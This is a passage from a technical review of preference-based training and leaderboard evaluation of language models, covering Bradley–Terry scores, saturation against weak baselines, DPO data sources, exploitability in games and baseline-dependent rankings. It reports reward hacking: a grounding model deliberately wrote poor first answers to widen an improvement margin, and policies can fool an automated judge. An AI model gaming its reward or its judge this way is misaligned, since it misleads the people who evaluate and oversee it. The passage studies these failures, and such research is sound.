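Conventional RLHF avoids the problem in one respect, because it maximizes the average score itself. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that raters prefer y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the opponent's responses gives

r(y) − (the opponent's average score).

The second term is the same for every y. Removing it therefore doesn't change the optimum, and training no longer has to sample from the opponent. The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ). The scores 3 and 4 differ by 1 whatever the opponent, so an excellent response leads a good one by as much as a good one leads a mediocre one.

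This depends on scores learned from comparisons, and those comparisons can saturate too. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons required to fit Bradley–Terry scores can grow exponentially with the largest score. When one response nearly always wins, each comparison gives little information about how far ahead it is. Near a win rate of 50%, an error of one percentage point in the rate shifts the implied score by 0.04. At 98.2%, overestimating the rate by one point raises the implied score by 0.82, and underestimating it by one point lowers the score by 0.45.

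If Bradley–Terry is false, the scores can also give wrong predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. In the earlier example, the solid answer S beats the weak answer W 80% of the time and the flashy answer X beats W 95% of the time. A reward model trained only on comparisons with W would predict that raters prefer X to S 83% of the time, because the odds of beating W are 19 for X and 4 for S, a ratio of 4.75. Raters actually prefer X to S 40% of the time. Even unlimited comparisons with W would not correct this error.

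Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the average log-odds no longer split into a score and a constant, so the opponent can't be left out. Zhang and Ranganath describe two alternatives that don't need the assumption. One is to learn the preference probabilities for pairs and sample from the opponent during training. The other is to train a model that directly predicts a response's average preference against that opponent. With either one, the developer has to choose an opponent again, and a poor choice brings saturation back.

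Zhang and Ranganath's experiments suggest that these choices can matter less than whether training succeeds. They trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8b, on two preference datasets, with the starting model as the opponent. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, whether the method assumed Bradley–Terry, and whether it averaged the preference probability, its logarithm or its log-odds. No option was consistently best, and the final training loss predicted the win rate much better than any of these choices. But the win rates ranged from 34% to 70%, so the runs didn't test an opponent weak or strong enough to saturate the win rate.

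A policy trained to maximize an unbounded score can also gain without limit from the reward model's errors. Xu and colleagues therefore count saturation as an advantage. Once a response clearly beats the fixed answer, its reward flattens, and training concentrates on prompts where the two are close. Their method scored 52.3 on an internal test, compared with 50.9 for conventional training. But it also used a different reward model, which reads both responses together, so saturation may not account for the improvement.

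The reward-shaping study tested a limit more directly and found that a lower cap on the reward, or a KL penalty ten times as strong, reduced reward hacking. The stronger penalty lowered the reward model's scores but raised the win rate. Flattening the reward can therefore help when high scores are unreliable, even though it removes the incentive to make real improvements in that range.

### Saturated rewards

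Many recent training methods make saturation worse by rescaling rewards. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards are nearly equal, the division enlarges the small differences between them, including those caused by the judge's random errors.

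*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a judge that gave each response an absolute score. As the policy improved, the scores in a group bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored the same responses repeatedly, its scores varied randomly by about as much as the responses differed from each other. The paper also tested ranking each group by comparing its members with one answer from the same model. This took fewer comparisons than comparing every pair, but it made the differences among the ranked responses harder to see.

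Suppose the judge returns only a win or a loss, and a group contains four responses with a score of 3 and four with a score of 4. Against the opponent at 0, there is a 77% chance that all eight win, in which case GRPO learns nothing from the group. Against the opponent at 3.5, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is only 0.6%.

A fixed checklist can saturate in the same way as a fixed opponent. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a policy on rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge applies to each response. In about 75% of response groups, every response scored at least 0.8. When a rubric stopped separating responses, it was almost always because they all met its criteria rather than because they all failed.

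### Saturated benchmarks

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores have reached a ceiling. Win rates against a weak baseline can meet both conditions even when the models differ in quality, and a stronger baseline could separate them on the same prompts.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a baseline provides by using each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of 750 prompts with a model as judge. On about 500 of the prompts, OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every rival. Verdicts that recorded only wins and losses would not distinguish the rivals on those prompts.

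A prompt is informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. If the judge is consistent and gives only wins and losses, at most about half of the comparisons can be informative, because on each prompt the baseline splits the models into those that beat it and those that lose to it, but doesn't order the models within either group. The study's judge also distinguished slight wins and losses from clear ones, which recovered some of the lost information. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share of any baseline. Baselines that made more prompts informative tended to produce rankings closer to the one from comparing all pairs of models (R² = 0.59).

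The share of informative prompts determines how large a benchmark has to be. If the better of two models wins 55% of the informative prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs 617 of them. That takes 1,012 prompts with the best baseline and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. Also using the size of each win or loss lowers the number needed with an average baseline from 1,143 to 930, which is still too many. If the better model wins 60% of the informative prompts, 341 prompts are enough even with o3.

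The baselines in these results differ in strength, but all are capable models. Game-playing programs can produce more extreme cases. *OptiArena* (2026) asks language models to improve an already competent program. Ten of the twelve models made the Connect 4 program worse, but in Othello and Hex, where the win rate was saturated, all twelve appeared to leave the program's strength unchanged.

A perfect win rate gives only a lower bound on strength. If a model wins 750 comparisons out of 750, its true win rate is at least 99.6% with 95% confidence, which under Bradley–Terry puts its score at least 5.5 above the opponent's. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry strengths to matches between game-playing programs. It adds a mild assumption that strengths are close to zero, because a program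 that never loses would otherwise have infinite strength. The four opponents that its trained agent always beat had fitted strengths in the weaker half of the pool.

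## What training against a weak reference rewards

Real improvements earn little extra reward against a weak opponent, because almost any decent response already beats it. The policy may still be able to win more often through an opponent-specific exploit, a change that raises its win rate against the training opponent but not against others. In the earlier example, switching from the solid answer to the flashy one is such an exploit, since it helps only against the weak answer.

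### Testing with held-out opponents

To look for an exploit, an evaluator measures the policy's win rate against held-out opponents (those not used in training) before and after training. Suppose that, on the Bradley–Terry scale, a policy starts one point above its training opponent, level with held-out opponent A, and one point below held-out opponent B. Training raises its win rate against the training opponent from 73% to 88%. The table gives hypothetical results for three explanations of that rise.

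| | Training opponent | Held-out A | Held-out B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Better responses | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Opponent-specific exploit | 88% | 45% | 22% |
| Responses that fool the judge, according to the judge | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| The same responses, according to people | 73% | 50% | 27% |

A response that fools the judge gets the same win rate from that judge as a better response does. For instance, a judge that favours long answers favours them against every opponent, so the evaluator has to change the judge to find the problem. Changing the judge wouldn't reveal that a response exploits a weak reference, because people may really prefer a flashy answer to a weak one. A full check therefore varies both the opponent and the judge.

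The size of a gain is harder to interpret than its direction. Because win rates saturate, a small gain against a very strong held-out opponent may reflect a large improvement, but saturation can't explain a fall in win rate.

Losing to a held-out opponent isn't evidence of an exploit either. In Munos and colleagues' experiments, the model trained against its starting point usually lost to the one trained against its own current version, but a saturated reward could produce that result just by slowing the first model's progress. Evidence of an exploit has to be a win rate against the held-out opponent that doesn't rise during training.

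Held-out opponents that resemble the training opponent may share its weaknesses, in which case an exploit will carry over to them. The most demanding held-out opponent is one trained to beat the finished policy. That opponent's win rate against the policy, minus one half, is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

### Exploits in poker and Go

In very small games, researchers can compute the best response to a strategy exactly. Kuhn poker, for example, has three cards. Each player puts one chip in the pot, gets one card, and can bet one more chip. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives exact average winnings for several simple strategies, including a "folder" that never bets and gives up whenever the other player bets. The best response to the folder is to bet every time.

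| Average winnings per hand, in chips | Against the folder | Against an equilibrium player | Against its own best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always betting | 1.000 | −0.111 | −0.333 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.144 | 0 | 0 |

Always betting earns about seven times as much as equilibrium play against the folder, but it loses to an equilibrium player. It loses three times as much to a player who knows the habit and responds by folding the lowest card and calling with the highest.

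Murgoci and colleagues also trained an agent to exploit weak players in Kuhn poker and in Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two betting rounds. It practised against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider set of its past versions, and a pool of hand-written weak strategies. They then tested it against hand-written strategies it had never met. The agent could see all earlier hands against its current opponent, except in some tests where they hid this history. The top row of this table shows their best-response ceilings averaged over each pool.

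| Average winnings per hand | Kuhn, training pool | Kuhn, held-out pool | Leduc, training pool | Leduc, held-out pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response (ceiling) | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| Agent | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Agent with history hidden | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

In Leduc the agent won 72% of the maximum possible winnings against the opponents it had trained against and 60% against opponents it had never met. In Kuhn poker it won 94% and 49%. So some of what it learned was specific to its training opponents, even though many of the new opponents in Leduc played variations on the training strategies, such as a milder version of a player who nearly always raises. Murgoci and colleagues take the agent's slightly higher total winnings against the new opponents in Leduc as evidence that its skill generalizes, but those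 opponents also offered more to win.

The agent nearly broke even against an equilibrium player, but it could still be easy to beat, because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit mistakes. Two of the weak Kuhn strategies also break even against the equilibrium player on average, although a best response wins 0.25 chips a hand from each of them.

The agent's advantage depended heavily on the history. With the history hidden, its winnings fell by half in Leduc, and in Kuhn poker they fell to about what equilibrium play earns. A language model that answers a prompt usually can't see what the other side wrote, let alone how that opponent has behaved before. It has to use the same policy against everyone, so it can't exploit one opponent and play safe against another. (A later section covers methods that limit exploitability while still exploiting.)

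A policy can also win against most opponents and still be beatable. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent called Solly to play a reduced version of Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how many times a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. Solly learned by playing against itself. In two-player games, it won 60% of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 55% of 1,000 against OpenAI's o3. It won 48% of 100 hands against people who had played the game for high stakes on Wall Street, but that sample is too small to distinguish 48% from 55%. Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against an agent trained only to beat it.

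Solly's exploitability is therefore at least about 6 points and may be higher, although an exploiting agent with a network four times as large did no better. Solly never trained against GPT-4.1, so its 60% against that model isn't an opponent-specific exploit. GPT-4.1 generally played as if nobody was bluffing and never used its option to bid again after a challenge. An evaluation against language models alone would have made Solly look much harder to beat than it is.

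An older example comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. It also won some games against other strong programs that it hadn't trained against but that had a similar weakness. It lost to human amateurs, who play quite differently.

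Developers can unintentionally weaken a policy this way. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise game-playing programs. They worried that the programs would overfit to the flaws of a fixed opponent, so whenever progress stalled they made the current champion the next opponent. They selected programs by winnings and measured exploitability only afterwards.

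One evolved module guessed the opponent's hidden cards from its earlier moves. Adding it raised exploitability, measured here in winnings, from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to deception, since a worst-case opponent can choose moves that make the module guess wrong. Upgrading the opponent in stages didn't prevent the problem.

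### Preference pairs from a strong and a weak source

Developers of language models often build preference data without a judge, by labelling a strong model's response as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected. An Intel dataset, for example, pairs responses from GPT-4 with responses from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. A policy trained on such data learns to beat one particular weaker model.

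A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It treats f(y) = β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the policy's implied score for a response y, where β is a constant, and minimizes −log σ(f(chosen) − f(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that, in one training step, a response becomes more likely if its true win rate against its opponents in the data is higher than the current policy implies, and less likely if it is lower. The change is roughly proportional to the gap.

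If every strong response meets only weak ones, all the strong responses have true win rates near 100%, and the data contain no comparisons that rank them against each other. The policy can also fit these data without learning what makes a response good. Suppose every chosen response has some mark of its source, such as a heading style, and one part of the implied score depends on this mark while another depends on quality. Each training step changes both parts in proportion to 1 − σ(d), where d is the current difference in implied scores. Once the mark alone produces d = 5, this multiplier has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so updates to the part that depends on quality are about 75 times smaller than at the start.

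Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, report results that fit this mechanism. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with DPO. Each run used 10,000 prompts, and the runs differed in where the responses came from:

- In direct pairings, the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger model or a human-approved answer in the original dataset, and the rejected response came from the model being trained.
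- In pooled data, several models answered each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst responses.
- In self-generated data, the model being trained wrote all the responses, and a reward model again picked the best and worst.

The source of the training data made almost no difference on five general benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 0.63 with every kind of data, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 0.56 and 0.58. The source did affect safety. Wang and colleagues trained models on prompts about harmful topics, then tried to make them comply with harmful requests, and had GPT-4o rate 100 responses. The attacks succeeded least often on models trained on self-generated data, more often with pooled data, and most often with direct pairings.

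When the model was trained on GPT-4o's responses paired with its own, the loss fell close to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly on self-generated data. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned superficial differences in style instead of what makes a response safe.

The evidence for that explanation is indirect. A linear classifier could separate two sources because one writes better responses, and a loss near zero shows only that the pairs were easy to tell apart. The attack rate isn't a win rate, and 100 responses per model leave a wide margin of error. A more direct test would remove stylistic differences from the chosen responses, or measure the trained model's win rate against responses from other sources. Still, the consistent advantage of self-generated data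 is hard to dismiss, since the model's opponent shared its style.

A theorem from Kim and colleagues helps explain why the damage appeared under attack. They show that two policies can minimize the DPO loss equally well but behave quite differently on responses that never appear in the data. In their idealized analysis, a training step doesn't change the implied score of such a response at all. In a real network, though, a step on a single pair also raised the probability of a response that resembled the chosen one. What the policy learns therefore spreads to responses outside the data, and the pairs do little to control which ones.

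### When weak pairs improve a strong model

This spreading can also help. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are worse than what it would write. They removed responses from UltraFeedback that came from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained two Llama models on the rest, either by imitating the chosen responses or by applying DPO to the pairs.

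| Average score on eight benchmarks | Before training | After imitating chosen responses | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

One of the eight benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, compares responses with a held-out baseline much stronger than anything in the training pairs. The smaller model's win rate against it rose from 18.7% to 22.4% and the larger model's from 24.9% to 26.3%. The gain from training on weak pairs therefore carried over to a stronger opponent, at least for the smaller model, whose improvement is less likely to be chance. The benchmark uses a model as judge, so we can't rule out that the judge was fooled.

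In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues used 50,000 prompts to train Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller 3B Llama model. Its average score rose by 0.4 points. Reversing the preference lowered the score by 0.7 points, and training the model to imitate its own responses lowered it by 1.2. These changes are small, but they show that it matters which response is preferred, and that including a weaker model's responses in the pairs doesn't by itself do harm.

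Geng and colleagues got larger gains by changing Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. The original recipe gathers responses from strong models, some with about 70 billion parameters, and pays about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. They replaced all of this with pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks. They found that the chosen responses only needed to be about as good as those of the model being trained. Above that level, the quality gap between the two responses in each pair mattered most.

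They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. The difference between two weak teachers' labels can point in the right direction even when each teacher's labels are misleading, so a student that is already better than both can improve with high probability.

Another of their experiments illustrates the risk of training a model to follow the difference between two responses. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. Before training, the model wrote about 6 headings per response. Afterwards it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. A reader who prefers three headings to two probably doesn't want 81, even though 81 goes further in the direction the training rewarded, and nothing in the pairs teaches the model where to stop. Such a model might lose even to the two-heading responses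 it trained against.

Geng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that strong-versus-weak pairs did little or no damage to general ability, but they disagree about what else the model learns. Geng and colleagues used eight benchmarks that cover knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, reasoning and coding, but not resistance to attacks. In their controlled experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own responses were the chosen side, so training strengthened tendencies it already had. In Wang and colleagues' direct pairings, the model's own responses were always the rejected side. Using two similar models isn't enough to prevent safety problems, because pairing a model with a larger one from the same family also led to poor safety.

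Training against a weak opponent also does less harm when preferences are nearly transitive. Suppose every preference probability is within ε of its value in a table that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and switching from response a to response b raises the win rate against the training opponent by more than 2ε. Each of the two win rates differs from its value in the table by at most ε, so b also does better than a against that opponent in the table. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a response that does strictly better against one opponent does at least as well against all of them. The switch can therefore lower the real win rate against any other opponent by at most 2ε.

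With ε = 0.02, for example, a switch that gains more than 4 points against the training opponent loses at most 4 points against any other opponent. The guarantee doesn't cover gains of 2ε or less, which may be pure exploits. It also applies only to single responses, since mixtures of responses can form cycles even when raters agree on a ranking. The preferences among the solid, flashy and weak answers lie 0.075 from the nearest transitive table, so the 15-point gain from switching to the flashy answer is exactly 2ε, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. How large ε is for real preferences between model responses is an open question.

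### A policy that writes its own opponent

Training can go wrong more directly when the policy controls the opponent. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to locate parts of objects in pictures, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a box around the part, criticizes its own answer, then gives a final one. The main measure of accuracy is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

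The training reward gives 2 points times the overlap for the first answer and the same for the final answer. It also includes an improvement reward, which depends on how much better the final answer is:

improvement reward = max(0, 2 × final overlap − the larger of 2 × first overlap and 2 × baseline overlap).

The baseline overlap comes from SAM 3, a separate segmentation model that processed every training picture in advance. To test whether the baseline was necessary, Mehrab and colleagues trained one version without it, so the final answer only had to beat the first. The accuracy of the first answers rose early in training, then collapsed towards zero. The collapse didn't happen with the baseline.

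They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which the model learned to write poor first answers because these widened the margin. To see how the baseline changes the incentive, suppose the final overlap is 0.8 and SAM 3's overlap is 0.5.

| Overlap of first answer | Improvement reward without baseline | Total of the three rewards without baseline | Total of the three rewards with baseline |
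|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The improvement reward is seven times as large when the first answer is poor. If the separate reward for the first answer stayed in place, however, the larger improvement reward would only offset the lower reward for the first answer, leaving the total unchanged. Training would then not favour accurate first answers, but this doesn't explain why they collapsed instead of drifting. The training curves can't show whether training favoured poor first answers, as Mehrab and colleagues conclude, or merely stopped discouraging them.

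With the baseline, the poor first answer loses 0.8 points, because a first answer below SAM 3's level no longer widens the margin. The baseline protects first answers only up to its own accuracy. First answers with overlaps of 0.5 and 0.7 both lead to a total of 3.2. When SAM 3 found nothing in a picture, the baseline overlap was zero and the model again competed only with itself. A weak external baseline would therefore have protected the first answers less. SAM 3 was a strong choice, scoring higher than every other existing system in the study on locating object parts. Mehrab and colleagues suggest a fixed number as an alternative but didn't test it.

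Playing against oneself doesn't always create this problem. When a method compares two samples from the same policy and rewards each for its own result, the two win probabilities add up to 1, so writing a bad response on purpose doesn't raise the total. The problem arises when a method rewards one answer's margin over another without penalizing the losing answer. Rewarding a language model for improving on its own draft would have the same weakness unless something else enforced the quality of the draft.

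## How model rankings change with the baseline model

Testing a policy against held-out opponents can show that it exploits its training opponent, but most automated leaderboards compare every model with a single baseline. How much a ranking changes with a different baseline depends on how far the judge's preferences depart from strong stochastic transitivity and how many models are nearly tied.

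### How a leaderboard with one baseline works

AlpacaEval follows the usual procedure. Each model writes one response to each of 805 prompts. A judge model compares each response with the baseline model's response to the same prompt and picks the better one. The software randomizes the order of the two because judges tend to favour whichever response comes first. The win rate is the average verdict over all the prompts.

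If every verdict is a plain win or loss, a win rate w measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(w(1 − w)/n). With 805 prompts, that is 1.8 percentage points at a win rate of 50% and 0.8 points at 95%. The difference between two models' win rates has a larger standard error, up to 2.5 points when both rates are near 50% and the verdicts are independent. Some of this noise cancels because both models answer the same prompts and are compared with the same baseline responses.

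AlpacaEval's maintainers used a paired t-test, which allows for this, and found that 150 prompts were enough to distinguish 74 of 78 pairs of models on the original leaderboard. Those models' win rates varied widely, from about 15% to 95%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, distinguishing two models one percentage point apart near 50% would take about 39,000 prompts each.

The maintainers also compared the judge's verdicts with people's. They note that this check doesn't show whether a win rate against a reference model is a good way to evaluate models.

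### The baselines of three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Baseline | Judge | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, 2023 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 805 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, from January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 805 |
| Arena-Hard, 2024 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 | 500 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, 2025 | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | 750 |
| WildBench, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,024 |

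AlpacaEval's first baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-4. GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time. On 3 January 2024 the maintainers replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo to make the benchmark harder and reflect the state of the art. The win rate of Vicuna 13B, a small open model, fell from 70.4% on the old leaderboard to about 7% on the new one. The maintainers changed the judge and its prompt at the same time, so the new baseline may not account for the whole drop.

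Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses. An automated pipeline picked the 500 prompts from 200,000 user queries, according to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). The first baseline was GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a copy of the results, OpenAI's o1-mini has the highest average, 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Version 2.0, released in 2025, uses o3-mini as its baseline. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' comparison, o3-mini separated rivals on the most prompts. The old baseline's age is a likely reason for the change.

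A benchmark's name doesn't always identify its baseline. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports Arena-Hard results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline, so they can't be compared with results against o3-mini. The judge also varies. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) notes that the code for version 2.0 uses GPT-4.1 as the judge by default, while the documentation lists Gemini 2.5 as the official configuration.

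Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue that a single baseline can make an evaluation noisy and biased, so *WildBench* has used three baselines from the start (a strong, a middling and a weak model) and averages the results.

### Twenty models, each in turn as the baseline

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They took 20 models that appear on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of responses four times, twice in each order, and they averaged the probabilities it assigned to naming one response rather than the other. Using each model in turn as the baseline gave 20 rankings of the same models.

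Only four of the 20 models held the same position in all the rankings. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two rankings. Xu and colleagues conclude that leaderboards with one fixed baseline are inconsistent and unreliable.

They trace the problem to non-transitive verdicts, which they counted prompt by prompt in four sets of three models. Their count is broad because it treats an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so it includes cases such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. That pattern can occur even if each response has a single score. For example, if A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 54% of the time. Without the tie rule, the count would include only true cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

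Xu and colleagues also use a softer measure of deviation. They predict each preference from the other two under the Bradley–Terry model, then average the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the predicted and observed preferences. This average is zero when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. The table gives all three measures, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as a second, weaker judge.

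| The three models | GPT-4 Turbo: broad count | GPT-4 Turbo: cycles | GPT-4 Turbo: deviation | GPT-3.5 Turbo: broad count | GPT-3.5 Turbo: cycles | GPT-3.5 Turbo: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 1.1% | 0.265 |
| Second and third close (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.2% | 0.259 |
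| First and second close (Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 1.9% | 0.263 |
| All close (Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 2.0% | 0.263 |

GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were less transitive when the models were closer in quality. Even for the closest set of models, the verdicts formed cycles on only 23 of the 805 prompts, compared with about 200 expected from coin flips.

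### Position bias

Most of those cycles involve a judge that favours one position in the prompt. Xu and colleagues call a verdict consistent if the judge still prefers the same response when the two swap places. In the closest set of models, all three verdicts were consistent on 217 prompts, and only one of the 23 cycles occurred on those prompts. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, swapping the responses changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging over both orders pulls many of the judge's preferences close to 50%, which explains why so many of its cases depend on the tie rule.

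For GPT-4 Turbo, averaging over both orders of each pair produced 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive cases than showing the pair once in a random order. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias isn't the only cause, because a few non-transitive cases remain on prompts where every verdict is consistent. In the closest set, the evidence for this is a single prompt.

Changing the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist of criteria cut the broad count from 68 prompts to 64. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made more verdicts consistent across the two orders, but it raised the broad count to 153.

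Newer judges may be less prone to this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the responses swapped places, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder test. Three judges changed their verdict at least 2.4 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 0.6 times as often.

### How many of the rank changes are near-ties

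When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts, no three models beat each other in a cycle. One cycle appeared when they kept a single verdict per prompt in a random order. Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. Even without cycles, the choice of baseline can change the ranking, including when one model beats all the others (a Condorcet winner).

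Their main example of a problem at this level involves GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-4o 50% of the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it actually won 72% of the time. If the verdicts were independent wins and losses, the discrepancy would be about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

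The example also doesn't reverse any ranking. GPT-4 Turbo ties with GPT-4o when either of them is the baseline, and leads by four points when the baseline is Claude 3 Opus.

In the figures of 20% and 61%, a swap between near-equals counts as much as a real reversal. Swapping two neighbours changes two positions, so if 39% of the 20 models (about eight) change position, as few as four swaps among the 190 pairs could account for it. Near-equals are common in AlpacaEval's own ranking of the 20 models, where nine of the 19 gaps between neighbours are 1.3 points or less, which is below the standard error of a single win rate near 50%.

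Comparing AlpacaEval's ranking with the one that Xu and colleagues built from all the pairs gives a more direct test. Eleven of the 20 models change position, none by more than two places. Seven of the 190 pairs change order:

| Pair that changes order | AlpacaEval win rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 51.3% and 50.0% | 1.3 |
| Yi 34B and Claude 3 Opus | 29.7% and 29.1% | 0.6 |
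| Llama 3 8B and GPT-4-0314 | 22.6% and 22.1% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B and Mistral Large | 22.6% and 21.4% | 1.2 |
| Mistral Medium and Mistral Large | 21.9% and 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B and WizardLM 70B | 14.7% and 14.4% | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B and Starling 7B | 14.7% and 14.2% | 0.5 |

So these two rankings order models differently only when the models are nearly tied. Similarly, *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) leaves its AlpacaEval 2.0 results out of the main text because the models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were too close together.

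This test favors the single baseline because GPT-4 Turbo is a reasonable choice for these models. With a much weaker baseline, more models win almost every comparison and end up nearly tied at the top. The test also doesn't show how much the rankings from two unusual baselines would differ.

### Rank changes with a consistent judge

Changing the baseline can also reverse a clear gap between two models even when the judge is consistent. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for prose, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly on each prompt. A specialist model scores 2 on code and 0 on prose, and a generalist model scores 0.9 on both.

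| Win rate | Against a baseline that scores 0 on both | Against a baseline that scores 2 on both |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| Generalist | 71.1% | 25.0% |

Against the weak baseline, the specialist wins 88% of the coding prompts, so its large lead there adds little to its overall win rate, and its weakness in prose lowers that rate more. Against the strong baseline, both models win few of the prose prompts, so the specialist's weakness there matters less and its coding skill matters more. A strong baseline therefore tends to favour models with uneven skills over consistent ones, and a weak baseline tends to do the reverse. In a direct comparison between the two models, the specialist wins 52% of the time.

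Adding more prompts would not remove this kind of reversal, because the true win rates differ. A developer could detect it by reporting win rates separately for each type of prompt.

### Playing every pair

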